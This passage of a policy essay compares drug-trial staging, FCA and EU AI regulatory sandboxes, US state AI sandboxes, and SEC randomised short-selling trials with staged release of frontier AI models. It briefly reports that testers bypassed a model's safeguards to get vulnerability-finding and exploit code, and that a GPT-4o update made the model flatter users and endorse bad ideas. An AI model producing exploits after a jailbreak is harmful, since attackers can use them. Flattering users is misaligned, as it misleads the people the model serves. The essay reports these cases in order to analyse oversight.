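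"Likely" here means a 95% chance of at least one case if everyone in the phase takes the drug. In phase III, many patients take the placebo or the older treatment instead, so the trial is less sensitive than it would be if everyone took the drug.

By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs pass phase I, a third of those pass phase II, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase III, so only about 6% get through all three.

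In a staged deployment, the pauses between stages matter as much as the number of people exposed at each stage. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men at intervals of about ten minutes, too short to see how the first man reacted before treating the next. All six went into intensive care with organ failure. European guidance now advises researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating others.

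After approval, the FDA collects reports from doctors, patients and companies, though these miss most side effects. It also searches insurance and hospital records, which, unlike the reports, show how many people took the drug. The agency can order further studies, add warnings or withdraw its approval, and it often needs to. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them had left the market for safety reasons or received a serious new warning or safety alert.

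### The rule of three

Careful drug trials miss so much for the same reason that 300 clean tests of a model can't rule out failure rates below 1%. If a side effect strikes each patient with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent patients all escape it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

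When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If no event occurs in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in an article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure.

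The rule works for events that are rare without the drug. Detecting an increase in a common event requires a comparison group. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 for arthritis, and many of the people who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 patients and found roughly twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

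Harms such as fraud also occur without AI, so it is hard to tell how much an AI system adds to them. A staged release can provide a comparison if the developer chooses the early users at random. If it chooses its most trusted customers instead, a low rate of fraud among them may only reflect that choice.

### Approving first and confirming later

Full trials take years, and some patients can't wait. In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

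Companies often finished these trials late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A company that already sells the drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Patients are also harder to recruit, because they can get the drug without risking assignment to a placebo.

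Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, sometimes based on further indirect measures. Some of the other drugs may also work, since a trial can fail to detect a real benefit, but patients and doctors still don't know whether they do.

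Reversing an approval can be slow even after a clear failure. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019, a confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, when the company has the strongest reason to cooperate. Companies must report on their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. An AI regulator that wants studies of a model's effects would likewise be wise to require that they be under way before the model goes on general sale.

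### GPT-2

AI developers have released models in stages since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only the smallest version at first because it feared people would use the model for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

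By then, two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model. A staged release can limit access to a model only while nobody else can build the same thing. OpenAI also hadn't announced beforehand what evidence of misuse would make it stop the release.

### The federal review of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, with selected partners instead of the public, The Information reported. The US government then set up its own early-access process. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, developers may show the government a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The developer and the government choose these partners together.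 The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of hacking ability.

The order thus provides for limited groups and a measurement, but it sets no rule for moving from one group to the next and gives no power to return to an earlier one. It explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that the criteria may cover too few models, and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

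Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different law, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had released on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was limited to a small group of partners. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend both models for everyone.

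Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to older models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

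If Anthropic's comparison is right, the marginal risk was close to zero and the withdrawal was a false alarm that left users without access for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also said that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong."

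In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

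OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. A preview limited to vetted companies suits the second purpose much better, because these companies do plenty of ordinary work but are among the customers least likely to attempt a crime. The group was also small. If each company counts as one independent case, a preview without problems rules out only those that would affect more than about one company in seven.

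OpenAI objected to making such previews the default because they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. This drawback is real, and it grows with the length of the stage. A developer or regulator can justify it more easily if they use the stage to answer a question they posed in advance.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but OpenAI's conduct fits its argument, since the company disliked the limits but accepted them as the quickest way to a broad release.

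*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an official version of this, called "release gate regulation." Regulators would authorise a high-risk model on the basis of independent tests. If the tests didn't show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Such a law would supply the missing rule for moving to the next stage, and developers could read it before building the model.

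### Who learns when the results stay secret

The White House finished its framework around August 1 and planned to share the details only with the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out. A large company that has read the rules can design its next model to meet them, while a newcomer has to guess what they require.

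Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's September 1 lawsuit to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, lists the withheld records in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is seven pages long, and most of the other records are emails telling AI companies which partners had clearance for early access.

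The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on a published test. But neither reason justifies withholding the rule for moving to the next stage, the number of models reviewed, or how often a review changed a release.

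Under this framework, the government learns what a model can do, the developer learns what the NSA's director chooses to share, and the partners learn from using the model. Federal test results would help California review its law each year, but the state has no right to see them, and neither do the American public, foreign governments or independent researchers.

Secrecy also makes it hard to find out whether the review works. Liu and colleagues could calculate that 43% of those cancer uses had a proven benefit only because the approvals and trial results were public. Nobody outside the government can do a similar check on the AI review by counting its false alarms and the dangers it missed.

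Federal testing may also be producing less public information. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He noted that CAISI's published work had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, and asked the White House to allow publication where possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which predate the June order, didn't provide for public transparency either.

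### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Trial patients are independent cases, because their bodies differ and one patient's liver failure doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of a model are identical, so a million conversations test the same model in a million situations. If it has a fault, every copy has it, and anyone who finds the trigger can publish it. The rule of three also assumes that the next case resembles the last ones, whereas an attacker searches for the one request that works.

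A large number of uses can be misleading even without attackers. Suppose 20 companies each run 50,000 tasks without a failure. If all million tasks were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three in a million. But tasks within one company resemble each other. To allow for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks per company and *ρ* is the correlation between tasks in the same company. With a correlation of just 0.01, the million tasks provide only as much information as about 2,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 670. A developer would learn more if the same million tasks were spread across 2,000 varied customers.

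Identical copies also make faults easier to correct. While a drug company cannot change a pill that a patient has already swallowed, a developer that can reproduce a fault can fix it in every copy at once, as Anthropic did with its new filter.

Unlike a drug's molecule, a model's users, tools and settings keep changing after approval. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that cheap further training can change a model's abilities without pushing it over a computing threshold. It recommends that reviewers also consider such changes, how widely a model is used, and whether its weights are public. OpenAI acknowledged that no test threshold can capture every way people might combine GPT-5.6 with other tools.

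Updates can also undo what an earlier stage established. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small share of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The model began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, and the company reversed the update within days. OpenAI had tested the update on a limited group and could reverse it, but the test measured whether users were pleased, and flattery tends to please them.

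Reversal was possible in these cases because the models ran on the companies' own servers. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Yet the federal plan was to exempt "open" models from review, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The case for testing is strongest just before a step that nobody can undo, although the exemption has a practical defence, since the strongest open models are usually less capable than the strongest closed ones. A developer could first offer a model through its own servers for several months, then publish the weights only if nothing serious had happened.

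Closed models can do permanent harm as well. Shutting one down doesn't recover data it helped someone steal, and even one catastrophe during a limited trial would be unacceptable. Staged deployment helps with harms that start small and show warning signs. Developers have to rely on tests and containment before any release for harms that could happen at full scale the first time they occur.

### Models that never leave the company

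Most rules on staged deployment apply when a developer lets outsiders use a model. By then, its own staff may have been using the model for months to write code and run experiments. The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests, so no limit on public release would have prevented it.

Stix and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that internal use should have its own rules. A company may give its strongest model access to its research computers and use the model to help build the next one. A fault could then spread into later models before any customer could notice it.

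The federal framework does little about the internal use of models. Its 30-day window is counted back from a planned release to partners, so the window has no start date if a developer plans no such release. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies place on the market, and its preamble excludes some used purely for internal processes. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, in addition to the regular summaries they send the state. But each developer decides what that review involves.

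The stages in drug law begin with the first person who takes a new drug, so a company can't skip the FDA's 30-day wait by testing the drug on its own employees. An equivalent for AI would begin with the first staff to use a new model for real work. A few researchers would use it with limited permissions and full logs, and the company would need to meet a written standard before giving the model to more people or connecting it to more of its systems. Without a rule like this, strict rules on release give developers a reason to keep their most capable models in-house, where regulators and the public will learn the least about them.

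## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms try a product on a limited number of real customers while a regulator watches, and the regulator receives a report at the end. In a staged release, by contrast, the developer usually decides what to measure and keeps most of the results. The term "sandbox" comes from software, where it means a sealed environment for running code that might do damage, but a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and doesn't physically contain anything.

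### How a trial runs

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. One early participant wanted to promise people moving house that it would sell their old home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value interest-free. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes this trial and the steps every participant followed.

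A firm had to apply and meet five criteria: a connection to UK financial services, genuine innovation, an identifiable benefit to consumers, a need for the sandbox, and readiness to test. If the FCA selected the firm, a case officer helped it design the trial and agree on limits. Most start-ups received a restricted authorisation, a licence to do only as much business as the testing plan allowed. The FCA could also waive one of its own rules, advise the firm on how a rule applied to it, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. The FCA made the house-sale company hold extra capital to cover any loans it might owe. Every firm also needed a plan for closing the trial early without hurting its customers.

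The trial ran for about six months, after which the firm wrote a final report and left the sandbox, often applying for a full licence. In principle, the regulator then uses what it saw to change a rule for everybody.

The house-sale company learned that demand was higher than it had expected, and customers' reactions to different prices led it to a price that was better value for them. The FCA draws no lesson from the trial for its own rules on mortgages.

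Firms can use a sandbox to learn how to comply with the law and whether anyone wants their product, while regulators can use it to learn what harm the product does and whether a rule prevents that harm or is only a hindrance. A sandbox can be very good for firms even if the regulator learns almost nothing, and most of the published evidence is about firms.

### The British record

In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those ran a trial. Three quarters of the firms in the first round completed their tests, and about 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. Around a third changed their business model significantly because of what they learned.

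The FCA also learned that banks were denying accounts to sandbox firms, particularly those that used blockchains or handled payments, in what looked like blanket refusals. It found that the rules themselves were an obstacle, because start-ups could rarely meet the conditions for becoming an insurer or running a trading platform, even for a small trial. But in 2017 the FCA responded by suggesting that would-be insurers find an established partner, and by inviting firms in this position to get in touch.

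One trial produced unusually good evidence about consumers. A large firm and a technology company offered customers a tool that spotted money they could afford to save, and those customers saved significantly more than a control group of similar people. It is the only trial for which the FCA mentions a control group.

The FCA ran seven rounds and then switched to accepting applications at any time. In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) released figures covering the period after this change.

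| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rounds, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the rounds, to the end of 2023 | 128 | 6 | 5% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA's sandbox, the best known in the world, has been taking in fewer than 20 firms a year, though some of the latest applications were still awaiting a decision. The firms are spread across payments, investments, insurance and lending. With so few trials of any one kind of product, the FCA will struggle to tell a fault in the product from a fault in the firm.

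The FCA seems to have noticed this. In *Innovation Insights*, its 2026 review of these services, it says it plans to have groups of firms test similar products together more often, because this gives comparable evidence on how a proposed policy works. It has started with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, ahead of new rules on cryptoassets.

### A study of funding

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful evaluation of the British sandbox. It uses data on how much money financial technology start-ups raised each quarter from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 firms by then, but the researchers removed large companies and firms with incomplete records, leaving 56.

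The study compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. The FCA chose both groups, so its preference for promising firms can't easily explain a difference between them. The study also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, stage of business and the sex of the chief executive.

Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Firms raised about 15% more after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, which is about half the average of 6.1%.

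The second result is easier to interpret. Firms raised nothing in the great majority of quarters, and Cornelli and colleagues handled the zeros by taking the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. This makes the size of the percentage effect depend partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. They also tried methods that handle zeros differently and still found that the sandbox helped.

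Sandbox entry helped firms, probably because investors took admission as a sign of quality and because case officers saved firms legal costs. The effect was largest for small, young firms and weaker where the chief executive had a background in financial law. It appeared within months of entry and faded after about two years. The journal version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to file patents.

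The study measures how much capital firms raised, not what the FCA learned, and it notes that the effects on consumers and financial stability could not yet be judged. If funding rose because investors trusted the FCA's choice of firms, it could have risen by the same amount even if nobody at the FCA had read the firms' final reports. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found signs that the sandbox also benefited the wider industry, but this finding also provides little information about regulation.

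Selection is a worse problem for the regulator than for the study. The FCA admits firms that are well prepared and can point to a benefit for consumers, so their trials will probably go better than trials of the same products by less careful firms. It also looks for novelty, and said in 2026 that it often rejects "buy now, pay later" schemes and peer-to-peer lenders because their products have become conventional or their benefits are unclear. Those are reasonable grounds for refusing free advice, but a conventional loan product with millions of borrowers can do far more harm than a new one with 200.

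### Trials that changed a rule

The FCA has said since 2017 that it feeds lessons from the sandbox into policymaking, but in its review of the first year it doesn't name a rule that changed as a result. In the 2026 review, it mentions that Amplifi, a sandbox participant that uses AI to make financial disclosures clearer, contributed to an FCA consultation. It doesn't say what difference the contribution made.

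Malaysia offers a clearer case. In 2017 its central bank used a sandbox to let companies that send money abroad verify customers' identities online, and later that year it issued rules that let other remittance companies do the same. The rules came only a few months after the first trials, so the bank may already have favored the change. In Spain, officials drew on an AI sandbox to write guides that help firms comply with the EU's AI Act but do not change the law.

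More than 50 countries have set up sandboxes for finance, so a handful of cases like these is weak evidence that sandboxes help regulators learn, as their supporters claim. The true number of rule changes prompted by sandboxes is probably higher, because officials rarely record why they rewrote a rule. They could make the link between trials and rule changes easier to trace by writing down before each trial which rule is in question and what result would lead them to change it.

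### When the regulator wants success

A regulator that selects a firm, helps it design a product and then announces its progress has a stake in the outcome. The FCA counts sandbox applications in its published figures on competitiveness and growth, which Parliament made one of its secondary objectives in 2023. In its 2026 review, the FCA noted that Amplifi later raised about £2.7 million. If investors treat admission as a mark of quality, as Cornelli and colleagues found, a participant that cheats its customers also embarrasses the FCA.

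The FCA would answer that it is strict. Banking Exchange's *First comments on “sandbox” results* quotes FCA official Christopher Woolard, who stressed that the aim was to remove ambiguity about the rules and that nobody was waiving consumer protections. The FCA also rejects most applicants. Nothing in the public record suggests that it has treated any participant leniently, but outsiders can't check, because it publishes the firms' names but not their final reports. It would help to publish those reports, including the failures, with trade secrets removed, and to give the final assessment to staff who had no part in choosing the firm.

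### Europe's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Companies can choose whether to take part. A company that does so agrees on a plan with a national authority, then develops or tests its AI system under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the act, but the company must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the company receives an exit report that it can use as evidence of compliance.

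National authorities must also report incidents and lessons learned to the AI Office each year and, where relevant, suggest revisions to the act. Europe has therefore written into law a process for using trial results to revise rules, which Britain left informal. Publication is again the weak point, because an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that became law in July 2026, moved the deadline for member states to have a working sandbox from August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). When negotiators agreed on the delay in May, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That was Spain, whose sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, according to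 Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Some tallies also count Denmark, whose sandbox mainly covers data protection.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, attributes the sandboxes' difficulties to a lack of capacity in national authorities, poor coordination between them and doubts about whether companies will want to take part. Companies that do take part may choose the most lenient country, a risk that the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) also raises.

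The new deadline lets countries open sandboxes too late for the results to help improve the first rules for high-risk AI before they apply. Those rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and runs a six-month trial like Britain's will get its first results in 2028, when every company will already have to follow the rules.

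### Making results comparable

Spain can learn a lot about the 12 systems in its sandbox, but 12 is a small sample for judging a rule. If none of the 12 had trouble with a requirement, up to 22% of similar companies could still have trouble with it, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Europe would need to combine results from many countries, which works only if their authorities record the same things. Suppose two countries each test software that ranks job applicants. One reports how many good candidates the software rejects, and the other reports the gap between men's and women's scores. Nobody could combine those results or use them to tell which product is better.

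*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) aims to standardise the sandbox process by dividing it into 29 activities, from early guidance to monitoring after a company leaves. It distinguishes a basic version, in which officials only explain the law, from an extended one that adds technical tests of qualities such as accuracy, bias and security. The extended version needs technical experts as well as the regulator's own staff, so a regulator on a small budget will be tempted to stop at the basic one, which mostly teaches companies about the law. The paper also derives 15 requirements for a shared testing platform from the activities and outlines open-source software that would set up the tests for each case.

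Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe how companies' experience with the EU AI Act could lead to changes in the law. Companies produce evidence as they adapt to the act, but one company's experience is not enough to justify changing it, so bodies such as national authorities and the AI Office have to collect and combine evidence from many companies before the European Commission can act. They also argue that some vagueness in the law is useful at this stage, because companies and officials work out what a requirement means by trying to apply it, and fixing the details too early would end that process. Companies can rightly object that they bear the burden of unclear requirements in the meantime.

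*Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish prototype that shows what better records might look like. This technical sandbox is a shared platform where companies and universities can try out AI tools, but it involves no regulator and offers no legal protection. Because early AI trials are often informal and differ between teams, the platform records each experiment's context, who approved it and what users did, so that other teams can reuse the evidence. The requirements came from interviews with only three companies, and the researchers haven't shown that such records would help a regulator make better decisions.

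In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal isn't binding, so countries can keep their own methods.

### Waiving rules in the United States

American AI sandboxes focus more on relief from existing law. Utah created the first state programme in 2024, and Texas followed with a law that took effect in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025.

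| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Department of Information Resources | White House science office, with federal agencies |
| What a company gets | A negotiated agreement, such as lower fines or time to fix a violation | Protection from enforcement of the waived state rules | A waiver or modification of federal regulations |
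| Length | 12 months, with one extension | Up to 36 months | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten |
| What lawmakers get | Yearly findings and suggested legislation | Yearly report with suggested changes to the law | Yearly report on rules to amend or repeal |

Utah's design is the closest to an information-generating rule, because the office starts with a question. It publishes a learning agenda, studies the topic and invites companies whose products could help answer the question. Its first topic was mental health, and in 2025 the legislature drew on its work to pass a law on mental health chatbots. The law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and bars their operators from selling what users tell them about their health. Few other AI sandbox programmes have contributed to a statute. But the office's first agreement with a chatbot company was only months old when the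 law passed, so lawmakers relied mostly on its research and consultations and very little on trial results.

A later Utah trial has a proper rule for moving between stages. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can continue without them. If they find no serious errors in those 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but far too high for a blood thinner, so requiring the same number of checks for every class of drug is hard to defend.

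Texas requires participants to report every quarter on how their system performs, how they are reducing risks and what users think of the system. The state can't waive the core prohibitions in the same law, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

The SANDBOX Act would go furthest. An agency that failed to answer a waiver application in time would be treated as having no objection, and the White House could overrule an agency that refused. Participants would have to report harm within 72 hours. Supporters argue that old regulations block useful products for no good reason, which is sometimes true, and that a waiver is an easy way to test whether a particular rule does so.

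Waiving a rule for one company takes few resources, but it can easily give the wrong answer about whether the rule is needed. Suppose a rule prevents harm to one customer in 2,000. A company that gets a waiver and serves 1,000 customers has about a 61% chance of seeing no harm, and the White House might then tell Congress that the rule is unnecessary. Ten such companies that measured harm in the same way would see five cases between them on average, and the chance that all ten would see none is less than 1%. A waiver programme therefore needs comparable records even more than Europe's sandboxes do. It also needs a comparison with companies that still follow the rule, ideally with waivers assigned at random. Both are less likely if waivers take effect because an agency ran out of time, since nobody would have agreed on what to measure.

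### Frontier models in a small trial

A sandbox works best for studying harms that are fairly common, appear within months and affect only the people in the trial. Many questions about AI involve such harms. For example, a hospital could learn whether its doctors accept wrong advice from a model, and a bank could learn whether its customers understand that they are talking to a machine.

Sandboxes mostly don't suit frontier AI risk. Limiting a trial to 500 customers limits how many people a bad loan can hurt, but a model that can help design a pathogen is just as capable with 500 users as with 500 million. The people most likely to misuse the model won't be in the trial, as with OpenAI's preview for vetted companies. An exit plan that relies on shutting the product down may also fail if the model has escaped its developer's control.

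Sandboxes also mainly attract small companies rather than frontier developers. In 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the FCA's sandbox and its related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. The EU offers its sandboxes free to small companies, most of which need help with the rules for high-risk products. Frontier developers have large legal departments and already deal directly with the AI Office. If Cornelli and colleagues are right that executives with legal training gain less from a sandbox, frontier developers have the least reason to apply.

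The amended AI Act allows the AI Office to run its own sandbox, mainly for products whose maker also built the general-purpose model they run on. A frontier developer's new agent could qualify. But the sandbox is optional, and small companies have priority. It also covers AI systems, while the duties to evaluate the most powerful models and reduce their risks are in a separate part of the act.

Regulators could learn more from frontier developers by using a supervised trial to test a reporting rule. For example, a developer could agree to a harmless, staged incident to measure detection. The regulator would also record when the company decided the legal deadline had started, and whether an outside engineer could work out what had happened from the report alone. Three or four such exercises would be enough to show California whether companies interpret "discovering" an incident the same way.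 Developers would be more likely to agree if the state promised not to fine them for what the exercise revealed.

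## Randomised trials of rules in financial markets

A regulator could learn what a rule does by exempting randomly chosen companies and comparing them with the rest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the country's stock markets, has run two trials roughly like this, using shares instead of companies. It planned a third, but a court stopped it.

### Why chance helps

Regulators usually change a rule in response to an event that also affects the results. In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned short selling of financial shares. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. *Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective* points out that regulators often impose such bans in response to shocks that may themselves move prices. If bank shares fell after the ban, that alone wouldn't show whether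 the ban had failed or had prevented a steeper fall.

Comparing bank shares with other shares doesn't solve the problem, because the SEC picked the banks for being in trouble:

observed difference = effect of the rule + difference that would have existed anyway

Choosing the shares at random makes the last term zero on average, even when the shares differ in ways that nobody measured. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as the groups grow. If results vary between shares with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in comparing groups of n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> shares is σ√(1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub>). For two groups of 500, that is about 6% of σ.

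### Regulation SHO

From 1938, American rules allowed short sales of exchange-listed shares only at a price above the last different price. Supporters of this "uptick rule" thought it prevented bear raids, in which speculators push a price below its true value. According to *Review of the Policy Debate over Short Sale Regulation During the Market Crisis*, an SEC study suggested in 1963 that the rule didn't prevent the harm it targeted, with the caveat that the data needed improvement. In 1976 the SEC proposed suspending the rule temporarily to see what happened, but it didn't run the trial until almost 30 years later.

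In 2004 the SEC adopted Regulation SHO, which included a temporary rule that let the agency exempt selected shares from limits on short selling. Staff took the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large and small American companies, sorted it by exchange and trading volume, and exempted every third company. A company's exact place on such a list has little to do with its prospects, so the selection was close to random, though not strictly a lottery. The exemption began in May 2005. The SEC had announced in advance that it would measure effects such as volatility and how easily people could trade, and that it could then remove the limits, keep them, or extend them to more shares.

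The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO* (2007) reports the results. For shares listed on the New York and American exchanges, the staff calculated short sales as a share of trading volume:

| | Four months before | First six months of trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 exempted shares | 24.4% | 26.3% | +1.9 points |
| 973 other shares | 24.3% | 24.2% | −0.1 points |

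Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of 2.0 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in share prices.

The limits therefore restricted short selling, but removing them did little harm. Fewer shares were on offer at the quoted prices, and smaller companies' share prices moved more within the day. The staff found no significant effect on daily volatility overall. On the first day, the exempted shares on these exchanges did 0.24% worse than the others, but over six months the two groups had similar returns.

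SEC staff also looked for bear raids, which should produce sudden falls followed by quick recoveries. Such reversals became somewhat more common over five-minute periods, but so did sudden rises followed by falls, which suggests a general increase in volatility rather than raids. The staff warned that traders might act differently if the change were permanent, and that manipulators might have behaved well because they knew the SEC was watching.

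Few sandbox trials have led as directly to a rule change as this one. In a speech published by the SEC (2006), an official reported that nine of 12 outside experts who discussed the evidence had supported removing the limits, while the other three gave no direct opinion. The SEC proposed repealing the limits that December and did so in July 2007.

Share prices began a long fall a few months later, and critics blamed the repeal. The trial couldn't fully test their claim because it had taken place in a calm market, and a limit that hardly matters in normal times may matter in a panic. Sirri's *Regulatory Politics and Short Selling* describes how the SEC, which had previously changed its short-selling rules only occasionally, issued many new ones from early 2008.

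In 2010 the SEC partly restored limits on short selling with Rule 201, which the National Law Review's *Trading halts and other trading restrictions* calls the "alternative uptick rule." Once a share has fallen 10% in a day, traders can sell it short only above the current best bid for the rest of that day and the next. The SEC adopted the rule without a trial, although it could have run one by applying the limit to a random half of the shares that fell that far.

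### Spillovers and reuse

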